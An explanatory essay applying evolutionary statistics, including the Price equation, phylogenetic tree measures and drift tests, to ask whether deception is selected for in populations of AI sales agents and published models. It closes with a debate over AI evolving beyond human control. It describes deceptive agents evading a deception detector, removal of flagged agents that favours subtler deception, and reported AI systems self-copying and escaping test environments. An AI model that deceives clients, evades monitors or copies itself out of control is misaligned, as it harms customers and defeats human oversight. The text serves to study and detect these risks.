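A third measure, the sum of pairwise distances, is 14 for the balanced tree and 13 for the lopsided one. The fourth, *mean evolutionary distinctiveness*, also accounts for time. It is high when living agents have long branches that they share with few others.

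*Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson, 2024) tested whether these four measures reveal what kind of evolution produced a tree. In the simplest simulation, each of the 32,768 agents was a single number, its fitness. To choose a parent, the program drew two agents at random and copied the fitter one. It drew four for strong selection and one for what the researchers call weak selection, which amounts to a neutral control.

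Other versions kept the two-agent contests but divided the population. One had 1,024 islands, with 1% of the agents moving to a neighbouring island each generation. Others had four or eight ecological niches, and agents competed only within their own niche. Each version had 50 runs of 262,144 generations.

The trees differed clearly between versions, but the differences were hard to interpret. The index of imbalance was lower than normal in every altered version, whether selection was stronger or absent. Evolutionary distinctiveness and the sum of pairwise distances fell under strong selection and rose without selection, but they also rose when the population lived on islands. If the company's agents served separate regions and rarely moved between them, their tree could look like that of a population without selection. Niches generally had weaker effects than islands or changes in selection,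 but some of these effects were still detectable in populations that also had spatial structure.

Switching selection off raised the sum of pairwise distances but lowered their mean. Under Moreno and colleagues' definitions, the sum is the mean multiplied by the number of pairs, which was the same in every run, so the two should have risen or fallen together. The two calculations probably used different measures of distance.

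The signatures were less clear in Avida, the world of self-copying programs. The researchers changed the strength of selection indirectly, by varying the chance that a parent dies when it reproduces. Strong selection had no significant effect on any of the four measures. Some effects changed direction when the tree's units were groups of identical programs instead of individual programs. For AI agents, a tree in which every copy has its own branch could lead to a different conclusion from one that treats identical prompts as a single unit.

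No fixed value of these measures indicates selection, so the company could compare trees from its normal runs with trees from neutral runs that have the same population size, duration and division into regions. If the trees' shapes differ consistently, selection is the likely reason, but the shapes do not reveal which trait it favours.

Agents on many separate servers may have no central record of their ancestry. Moreno and colleagues reconstructed ancestry trees from inherited markers. Each generation adds a random number to a list that descendants inherit, so two agents' lists match up to the point where their lineages separated. After 262,144 generations, keeping 435 markers per agent was usually enough to recover the same effects as a perfect record. With language-model agents, the markers should be kept out of the prompt so that they can't influence behaviour.

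When the company has tested only some of its agents, it can also use a pedigree to estimate scores for the rest. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (Lalejini, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) gives an untested program the score of its nearest tested ancestor or relative. This assumes that close relatives perform alike, which may not be true after a heavy rewrite. The paper uses the estimates to reduce the testing needed to choose parents, and the benefit varied between problems. Such estimates are unsuitable for measuring transmission, because a child given its parent's score will show no difference from its parent.

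### Frequencies over time

Sometimes the only record is how common a variant was at different times. Suppose the company didn't record parentage, but counted each week how many prompts contained the sentence "Never hesitate". *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) presents the *frequency increment test*, a way to check whether drift alone could explain such a series.

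Drift is as likely to raise a variant's share as to lower it, but the size of its typical step varies. Steps are larger when the share is near one half and when more time passes between counts. The test therefore rescales each change. If the share is *ν*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ, the rescaled change is

*Y*ᵢ = (*ν*ᵢ − *ν*ᵢ₋₁) / √[2*ν*ᵢ₋₁(1 − *ν*ᵢ₋₁)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁)].

Under drift, these values approximately follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. A *t*-test then checks whether their actual mean *Ȳ* is too far from zero. With *L* changes whose standard deviation is *s_Y*, it calculates

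*t* = *Ȳ* / (*s_Y*/√*L*)

and compares the result with a *t*-distribution with *L* − 1 degrees of freedom. The company might have these counts:

| Week | Share of prompts with the sentence | Change | Rescaled change *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | | |
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.177 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.031 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.12 | +0.189 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.144 |

The mean of the rescaled changes is 0.120 and their standard deviation is 0.102, so *t* is 2.34 and *p* is about 0.10. Although the share of prompts containing the sentence rose from a fifth to a half, the test does not reject drift.

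The test is this cautious because it was designed for populations of unknown size, where drift might be very strong. It has to estimate the strength of drift from how much the four changes differ. But the company knows that it has 100 agents and replaces 20 a week. If it chose them at random, drift would typically move the share by about six points in four weeks, so a rise of 30 points would be extremely unlikely. When researchers know the population size and the rules of replacement, simulating the neutral process is much more powerful than the general test.

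Even when a test rejects drift, biased mutation may explain the result instead of selection. Feder and colleagues' model has no mutation, but the company's rewording model might insert "Never hesitate" into many of the prompts it edits. The sentence's share would then rise steadily even if it had no effect on success. A simulation has to include this tendency, or the company has to measure it in neutral runs. Even if selection is responsible, it may be acting on another sentence that always occurs in the same prompts. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limit for completely linked genes.

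### Short and coarse records

The frequency increment test needs at least three time points, because a single change gives no estimate of the variation between changes. It also assumes that the population size is constant, the counts are accurate and the variant's frequency stays well away from 0% and 100%.

The power to detect selection from a record of a variant's share depends on how long the record is. Weak selection barely changes the share over a short record, while strong selection can take the variant to 100% between two counts. A record is most informative if it covers most of the variant's rise but stops before the rise ends. A variant takes about 29 rounds to go from 50% to 95% with a selection coefficient of 0.10 per round, the value in the competition test with exact copies.

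Feder and colleagues tried the test on viruses that had evolved at high temperatures. It detected selection for only one mutation, although most were probably beneficial. The researchers had estimated each frequency from at most ten viruses. In yeast, where the samples were larger, the test detected two of three mutations that were probably all beneficial, but only after the researchers cut the series to suitable lengths.

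When each run has data only from its start and end, the changes from several runs can be combined in a single test. Feder and colleagues did this with repeated competitions between evolved yeast and a reference strain. The company could do the same with ten short runs, which would give it ten changes to test instead of one.

Studies of language change show that the test's result can depend on how a record is divided into periods. Newberry and colleagues (2017) used the test to ask whether English past-tense forms such as "sneaked" and "snuck" replaced each other through selection or drift. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues repeated the analysis of 36 verbs in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), using 13 ways of dividing 200 years of text. Most divisions gave signs of selection for three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones.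 "Sneak" showed selection under nearly every division into periods of varying length, but under none into periods of equal length.

Karjus and colleagues also simulated drift without selection. With yearly data, the test wrongly reported selection about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. False alarms became more frequent when they combined years into longer periods, and they suggest this is because combining years smooths out the noise. Averaging also makes neighbouring changes resemble each other, whereas the *t*-test treats them as independent. If the company wants fewer data points, it should keep the count from every fourth week instead of averaging four weeks.

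The test can also miss obvious selection. If clients first reward a sentence and later punish it, the rise and fall cancel out and the series looks like drift. The test can miss a variant that stays near zero for a long time and then takes over rapidly, because most of the record shows no change. Cutting off the flat part may help, but choosing where to cut after seeing the result makes a false alarm more likely.

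Later methods avoid some of these failures. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which variants can disappear or take over completely, and simulates 1,000 series under drift to judge whether the observed series is unusual. The paper compares the methods on the same 36 verbs with periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. In 30 of the 108 cases, the rescaled changes were too far from a normal distribution for the frequency increment test to be reliable. The new method does not assume a normal distribution, but its results still varied with the length of the periods.

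Guerrero Montero and colleagues add that the cause of selection cannot be inferred from its strength alone. To investigate one possible cause, they compared English verbs whose regular past tense repeats a similar sound, as in "betted", with verbs whose regular past tense does not. The comparison indicated that avoiding the repetition often outweighs the general preference for regular forms. The company could similarly compare sentences that encourage speed with sentences that do not, but to do so it would have to measure a trait, namely what each sentence tells the agent to do.

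### A detector that makes mistakes

Often the company can measure deception, but only with a classifier that makes mistakes. The classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of deceptive agents that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of honest agents that it does not flag. If *z* is 1 for a deceptive agent and 0 for an honest one, the probability of a flag is

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*z*.

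The first part is the same for every agent, so it has no covariance with fitness. If the errors are unrelated to fitness among agents with the same true value of *z*, the measured covariance is therefore the true one multiplied by

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

With a detector that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured selection differential is on average 0.85 times the true one, so a true differential of +0.020 appears as +0.017. The detector makes selection look weaker but doesn't reverse its direction unless it is worse than guessing, which makes the factor negative.

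Errors that are related to fitness are more harmful. Suppose 10% of the 20 agents that the company copies and 10% of the 20 that it removes are deceptive, so there is no selection for deception. The detector often mistakes a confident tone for deception, and confident agents win more contracts. It therefore wrongly flags 15% of the honest agents in the copied group, but only 5% of those in the removed group. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 22.5% of all agents in the copied group and 13.5% in the removed group. The calculation would then give a selection differential of +0.018, when the true value is zero.

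Errors can also change between generations. Suppose the rewording model leaves each agent as deceptive as its parent, but phrases the false claims more subtly. Selection raises the share of deceptive agents from 20% to 30%, while the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%:

| | Parents | Descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Truly deceptive | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
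| Flagged by the detector | 22% | 18.5% |

The measured selection term is 0.85 × 10, or +8.5 percentage points. Since the flagged share fell by 3.5 points, the transmission term must be −12 points. All the deception was passed on and it only became harder to detect, but the company would conclude that clients reward deception and the rewording model removes it. As Frank explains, the second term of the Price equation includes everything other than selection, so it also includes any change in the detector's accuracy.

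The danger is greatest when the detector influences survival. If the company removes the agents that its detector flags, deceptive agents that escape detection leave more descendants than those it catches. Subtle phrasing then spreads by selection, even if the rewording model has no tendency to produce it. A falling number of flags could mean that the agents are becoming either more honest or harder to catch.

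### Testing archived agents again

The company can distinguish these two explanations if it has kept its old agents. Microbiologists freeze samples of evolving bacteria so they can later compare ancestors and descendants under the same conditions. Software is easier to copy, but the company has to save each agent's prompt, language model version, settings, tools and memory, as well as the tasks it faced.

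The company can run agents from week zero and week ten on the same new tasks, with the same simulated clients, and score both groups with the same version of the detector. This removes any difference caused by changes to the tasks or the detector between the two weeks. If the provider has withdrawn the old language model, the company can still rescore saved transcripts, although these cover only the situations the agents happened to meet.

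Using one fixed instrument is necessary but not sufficient, because someone also has to check it separately for each generation. If the company only runs the original detector again, it will overlook the same subtle claims in the later agents and repeat the original mistake. For sales claims, the company could compare a random sample of statements with its own records of delivery times and prices, as the auditor in the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues did with the bidders' private profiles. The checkers should not know which generation wrote each statement. The sample must include statements that the detector did not flag, to reveal the cases it missed.

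Once the company knows the detector's accuracy for each generation, it can correct the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85, or 20%, for the parents and (0.185 − 0.05)/0.45, or 30%, for the descendants. The corrected rate rises by ten points, matching the actual change, whereas the uncorrected rate fell. The correction needs a reasonably large checked sample, however. If the sample contains only 40 deceptive descendants, an estimated sensitivity of 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

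Traits measured from a model's internal features likewise need a new check against known examples of deception in each later model.

### Proxy traits

If the trait itself is out of reach, the company can measure a *proxy*, another trait that is correlated with it. Confident wording might be a proxy for deception. Suppose a small audit has established that agents whose wording is one unit more confident are on average *b* units more deceptive. One can then write an agent's deception as *b* times its confidence plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with confidence. The selection differentials are related by

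*S*(deception) = *b* × *S*(confidence) + Cov(relative fitness, remainder).

Selection on the proxy carries over to the hidden trait in proportion to *b* if the last term is zero. The term is zero when, among equally confident agents, the more deceptive ones are no more or less successful than the rest. A high correlation between the proxy and the hidden trait does not guarantee this.

The sign can even reverse. Suppose confidence and deception correlate at 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Clients like confidence, which has a selection gradient of +0.5, but avoid agents they have caught lying, so deception has a gradient of −0.5. The differentials are

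confidence: 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = +0.2

deception: −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.2.

Selection favours confident agents and reduces deception. If the company monitored only confidence, it would conclude that deception was spreading.

If a proxy correlates positively with the hidden trait, the trait's correlation with fitness is certain to have the same sign as the proxy's only when the squares of the proxy's correlations with the trait and with fitness add up to more than 1. For example, if the proxy correlates with fitness at 0.5 and with the hidden trait at 0.8, the squares add up to 0.89, and the hidden trait's correlation with fitness could be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.92. If the proxy's correlation with the trait is 0.9 instead, the sum is 1.06 and the trait's correlation with fitness must be positive. If the proxy correlates with fitness at only 0.3, it must correlate with the hidden trait at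 more than 0.95 to guarantee the sign.

Geneticists can use a proxy with more confidence when they know enough about the mechanism. Kimura and Crow (1978), in *Effect of overall phenotypic selection on genetic change at individual loci*, calculate selection on a gene variant from its effect on a measured trait. For a normally distributed trait, they multiply that effect by the trait's selection differential and divide by the trait's variance. If a line in a prompt speeds up replies by half a standard deviation, and speed has a selection differential of 0.2 standard deviations, the line's advantage is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. This works only if the line has no other effect on success. If it also encourages false claims that clients punish, the true advantage will be smaller.

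A proxy can also stop working during a run. For example, a rewording model might learn from its instructions to keep every pitch confident, and honest and deceptive agents would then sound alike. Auditing a few agents every week would reveal this change, but an audit only at the start of the run would not.

### Narrowing down the unknown target

Data without trait measurements can establish that selection is occurring, but not which trait is being selected. For example, if every deceptive agent were quick and every honest agent slow, the descendant counts, family tree and weekly frequencies could be identical whether clients rewarded speed or false claims.

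Traits that can be measured still help show how much of the heritable variance in fitness remains to be explained. In the company's population, the heritable part of the variance in relative fitness was 0.10. Suppose a regression on speed and reply length, the two traits the company can measure reliably, accounts for 0.06 of this. The remaining 0.04 must come from something else that agents inherit. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so if deception is unrelated to speed and length, selection could raise it by up to 0.2 standard deviations a week. If its standard deviation is ten points, that is two points a week. The company observed exactly this rise, so deception would remain a possible target of selection, but only if it accounted for all of the remaining 0.04.

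## Evidence from published models and shared text

The company can rerun a week with parents chosen at random, or retest its old agents, because it owns the whole population. Suppose it publishes the language model behind its agents, and other firms download, alter and republish it. Two years later, many of the model's descendants make false promises to clients. Nobody can rerun those two years with firms choosing their models at random, so there is no neutral control.

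The pedigree is also incomplete, because publishers need not declare which model they started from. Some models have several parents. A developer can *merge* models by combining their weights, or *distil* one model by training another on its answers. Laboratories keep adding models they trained from scratch. Demand also changes, so a trait that attracts users one year may put them off the next.

### Several parents and newcomers

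Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extension of the Price equation handles merged models and newcomers by counting links between parents and descendants. A merge of two models has two links and a newcomer has none. If *c* is the number of links from a parent, *d* the number of links to a descendant, and *z* and *z′* are their traits, the change in the average is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*c*, *z*)/*c̄* + E(*z′* − *z*, over all links) − Cov(*d*, *z′*)/*d̄*.

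The first term is the selection part, and the second is the average change along a link. Adding both to the parents' average gives an average of the descendants in which each counts once per link. That average omits newcomers and counts a merge of two models twice. The third term corrects it to the ordinary average.

Suppose models A, B and C make false promises in 20%, 40% and 60% of their sales pitches, and the next generation has four models:

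| Descendant | Trait | Change along each link |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of A | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Merge of B and C | 0.60 | +0.20 from B, 0.00 from C |
| Altered copy of C | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Newcomer | 0.80 | none |

The average rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The parents average 0.45 when weighted by links, so selection contributes +0.05. The average change along a link is +0.10. The descendants average 0.55 when weighted by links, compared with 0.60 unweighted, so the third term is +0.05.

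If B and C each get half the credit for the merge, selection instead contributes +0.033, transmission +0.100 and the newcomer +0.067. Both splits are exact, so anyone reporting a selection term for a population with merges has to state how they credited the parents.

Undeclared parents are a worse problem. If the "newcomer" is an altered copy of C, the correct values in the link version are +0.08 for selection, +0.12 for transmission and zero for the third term. Omitting the link to C underestimates selection by more than a third. Distillation is especially easy to overlook because the new model may share no weights with its teacher.

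### The family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to use and alter. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models it listed. Publishers can add a tag naming the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. The tags cover merges, *fine-tunes* (models given further training), adapters (small sets of added weights) and quantised versions (compressed copies). IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of the 18 models derived directly from it had descendants of their own.

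The researchers first compared the models' metadata, short structured descriptions that list properties such as licence, language and task. They used only fine-tunes, so that each model had one parent. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child had changed at random, siblings would have resembled their parent more than each other, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. The siblings must therefore have tended to change in the same direction.

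A few very large families probably dominate this result. A parent with two children supplies one pair of siblings, while a parent with 500 supplies 124,750. The data contained about 120 million sibling pairs but only 191,072 links between parents and fine-tuned children, so the average child had about 1,250 siblings.

Laufer and colleagues then examined individual traits. For licences and tasks, they counted how often a child's label differed from its parent's. Models can list several languages, so for languages they measured how much the parent's and child's lists overlapped. If the parent lists A, B and C and the child lists B, C and D, they share two of four languages, which counts as half a change.

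| Trait | Amount of change | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differed in 15% of parent-child pairs | From restrictive or commercial licences to permissive and copyleft ones |
| Language | Far fewer languages listed by children | From many languages to a few, usually including English |
| Task | Differed in 23% of pairs | From feature extraction, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning |
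| Documentation | About half as long in children | From detailed descriptions to short, often automatically generated ones |

Laufer and colleagues tested whether licence changes had a consistent direction by looking for an order of the 20 most common licences in which models mostly moved from earlier licences to later ones. The best order matched the more frequent direction of change for 132 of 140 pairs of licences, and 84% of all individual changes. Picking the best order after seeing the data guarantees a match better than one half, but a match this close is very unlikely to arise by chance. They call these directional changes "drifts", although drift in population genetics has no preferred direction.

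Publishers declare the labels themselves. A child model listed as English-only may still answer in French, and some label changes may reflect new forms on the website. Some of the new licences also appear to break the terms of the parent's licence, so a new label doesn't always give users a new legal right.

### Why these trends are not yet evidence of selection

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the trends reflect environmental pressures, such as strong demand for English-language products. Demand may well be why developers make these changes, but a consistent difference between parents and children is evidence of a transmission effect, with the developer as the mutation operator. This difference would appear even if models with permissive licences had no more descendants than others.

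The population can even move in the opposite direction to the licence changes. Suppose there are 1,000 models with restrictive licences and 1,000 with permissive ones. Each restrictive model has three children, and a fifth of these children switch to a permissive licence. Each permissive model has one child, which is also permissive. All the switches are towards permissive licences, yet the permissive share falls from 50% of the parents to 40% of the children. Selection lowers the share by 25 percentage points, and transmission raises it by 15.

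To test for selection on licences, researchers would need to count the descendants of every model, including those with none. As with agents in an archive, they would have to compare models published at about the same time and count descendants over equal periods, such as the first year. The website's creation dates are accurate only from March 2022. Still, a first estimate is possible because Laufer and colleagues have published their data, which includes dates, licences and declared parents.

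A licence could also spread by hitchhiking with other traits. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences, and they may have many descendants because they are capable and well known. Comparing similar models that one company released under different licences would help isolate the licence's effect.

Researchers also have to decide what the population is. If it consists of published models, a model's fitness is the number of published derivatives it has. If it consists of running copies, fitness depends on how widely the model is run, so a model with a million users and no derivatives is very fit. Download counts indicate this use only roughly, because one download can serve one user or thousands.

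### Reconstructing a missing pedigree

When publishers don't declare a model's parent, its answers can suggest which models it is related to. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies a method geneticists use to compare populations, treating each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. Every model continued each of 128 unfinished texts 32 times. The program compared the first four characters of the continuations instead of their tokens, because models divide words into tokens differently.

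If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of a given continuation in two models, the similarity of the models is

*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²),

where the sums cover all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is one prompt, which the first model continues with "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, while the second uses each half the time. *S* is then 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.5), or 0.89. The distance between the models is −ln *S*, here 0.11, and a standard algorithm builds a tree from all the distances.

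The researchers tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B with publicly known histories. It recovered the correct tree with mathematical prompts, but with prompts about code it found the right branches and put the root in the wrong place. That error matters for measuring transmission because the root determines which models are ancestors.

In a larger comparison of 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models into their known families. But it mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which came from different developers who had trained on versions of the same web archive. Similar answers can therefore come from shared training data as well as from descent. Chat services add hidden text to each prompt, which makes their models harder to compare. The algorithm also places every model at the tip of a branch, even though parents such as Mistral 7B are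 still available and belong at the forks.

The distances also predicted benchmark scores, with an average correlation of 0.68 for model families left out of the fitting. Yax and colleagues present this as an inexpensive way to estimate ability. But it could mislead a study of selection, because two unrelated models that have acquired the same abilities may look like relatives. Researchers who build a tree from answers should test selection on traits they measured separately, and check the tree against pairs of known relatives.

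For open models, the weights could also help to identify which model in a pair is the parent. Laufer and colleagues mention research in which models with larger weights tended to be higher in the family tree.

A more direct method is to give each copy a heritable tag. Moreno and colleagues used simulations to test inherited lists that gain one random number per generation, and these would also work for published models. If the numbers range from 0 to 255, two lineages have a 1 in 256 chance of adding the same first number after they split, which would make them look more closely related than they are. With only two possible numbers, the chance is 1 in 2. Some families on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, and at one byte per number, a list covering 40 generations would take up only 40 bytes.

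Tags work only if publishers preserve them. If someone deletes a model's list of tags, the model will appear to have no ancestors, and copying another model's list can make unrelated models look related. Developers who merge models have to keep the lists of all the parents. Distillation trains a student model on the teacher's answers, so a tag stored beside the teacher's weights doesn't reach the student unless the student's developer adds it. Comparing the two models' answers might still reveal the relationship. Neither tags nor answer comparisons can recover branches that left no surviving models, so descendant counts from a reconstructed tree will be too low.

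### Inheritance through public text

A model can also influence later models without anyone copying it, if its writing ends up in their training data. A new model learns from millions of texts by different writers and models, so its pedigree has too many links to be of much use. Tracking the frequency of words and phrases is more practical.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analysed this process with *n-gram models*, which predict each word from the few words before it. In every round, a program fits a model to a collection of texts, replaces a fraction *α* of the collection with text from the model and starts again. In the simplest version, the model draws each word independently. If a word's share is *μ* and it appears *K* times among *M* new words, its next share is

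(1 − *α*)*μ* + *αK*/*M*.

On average, *K*/*M* equals *μ*, so the expected share doesn't change. The actual share varies by chance, with a variance of *α*²*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*M*. When *α* is 1, this is the standard model of genetic drift. A word that appears once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100,000. If the program has replaced the whole collection, a word lost this way can't return.

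Riis ran the process for 12 rounds on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that generated each word from the two before it. When each round replaced all the text, only 41% to 47% of the distinct words and 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences survived. When each round replaced a quarter of it, 83% to 86% of the distinct words survived. Nothing in the process disfavoured rare words, so their disappearance from public text would not be evidence that readers or websites reject them.

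Filtering text before publication introduces selection. Riis studied writers that look several words ahead and avoid continuations that would later fail. If they publish text that simply reflects existing patterns, a model with a short memory can eventually reproduce everything in the shared collection, and looking ahead stops being useful. If publication favors text that meets a standard such as correctness, and meeting it requires longer patterns, those patterns can persist. In a matched simulation of 40 rounds, the long-range structure almost vanished without such a standard and settled at a positive level with one.

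Filtering may not preserve variety. In the Conan Doyle experiment, a filter that avoided unfamiliar word sequences kept the model producing familiar text for longer but made that text more repetitive. Similarly, publishing only finished proofs or working programs can help later models imitate good results, but it removes the failed attempts from which they could learn how to search for a solution.

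Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models. In his simplest model, the writer reproduces each word's frequency without bias, whereas a real language model may prefer certain phrases, which can hide selection by editors. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of published articles, in 14% of the drafts by models trained on them, and in 12% of the drafts that editors then publish. The models raised its frequency by four percentage points and the editors lowered it by two. Someone who could see only published text would find a rise of two points and might conclude that editors like the phrase. Separating the two effects requires a sample of the rejected drafts.

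### Breeding or an ecosystem

Researchers also disagree about whether deployed AI is approaching a dangerous kind of evolution. In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warn that current trends could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

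Their best argument is that stricter control, if imperfect, can strengthen selection for escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares such control to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. If defenders delete 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only 90% of those that hide well, the hidden programs are ten times as likely to survive. If defenders delete 50% and 45%, the hidden programs are only 10% more likely to survive. However, stricter control also leaves fewer programs in which a better way of hiding could arise.

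The paper also argues that breeding is riskier for AI than for animals. Farmers bred cows for milk, which has little to do with a cow's ability to escape human control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control. Rogue systems would not need to surpass human intelligence, since even the rabies virus can manipulate its hosts.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had earlier argued that AI is domesticated. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* defends this view against the new paper. Boudry argues that developers and users choose which systems to copy, and that they mostly want obedient and helpful ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues consider a step towards an ecosystem, still selects agents by benchmarks that people chose. Boudry compares AI users to the many farmers who bred dogs and crops. They choose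 independently and have different preferences, which makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. He also points out that chess programs became far better than people without becoming harder to control.

Boudry also sets a demanding standard for evidence, requiring that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and that deception be heritable and increase fitness in the environment where selection occurs. He thinks that deception currently reduces fitness because developers train against it. He accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing them. However, he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software rather than the end of humanity.

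Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible and that regulators should not wait for certainty. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that animal breeders also judged their animals by appearance and behaviour for millennia, and that excessive precaution has its own downsides.

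Unwanted traits can spread even when humans control the copying. The sales company's managers are breeders in this sense, yet they can spread deception by copying the agents that win the most contracts. In the markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, people set the payment rule, and accuracy collapsed although nobody had selected against it. Boudry can fairly attribute such harm to human choices, but that doesn't make the harm less likely.

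An AI system's ability to copy itself is not, on its own, evidence of selection. A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that agents running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. To show selection, investigators would also have to find that differences between the escaped agents affected how many copies they left, and that the copies inherited those differences.

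Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking deployed systems for five properties: the ability to create copies, changes that persist in those copies, ways of producing variation, selection pressures, and access to outside tools and resources. These checks would show whether evolution is possible. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models, which would help to show whether evolution is happening.

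The most direct measure of the move from breeding to an ecosystem is the share of new copies that no person decided to make. If Boudry's claim about domestication is right, deceptive systems should leave fewer descendants than equally capable honest ones. Testing this requires audits that can find deception the developers missed.

The argument about cognitive ability depends on how strongly ability correlates with resistance to human correction, which researchers could measure among candidate models before developers choose between them. If ability has a selection gradient of +0.5 and the correlation is 0.3, selection on ability raises resistance by 0.15 standard deviations per round. To stop the rise, developers would need to select against resistance with a gradient of −0.15 or lower. If the correlation is zero, as Boudry's chess example suggests, selecting for ability does not raise resistance.
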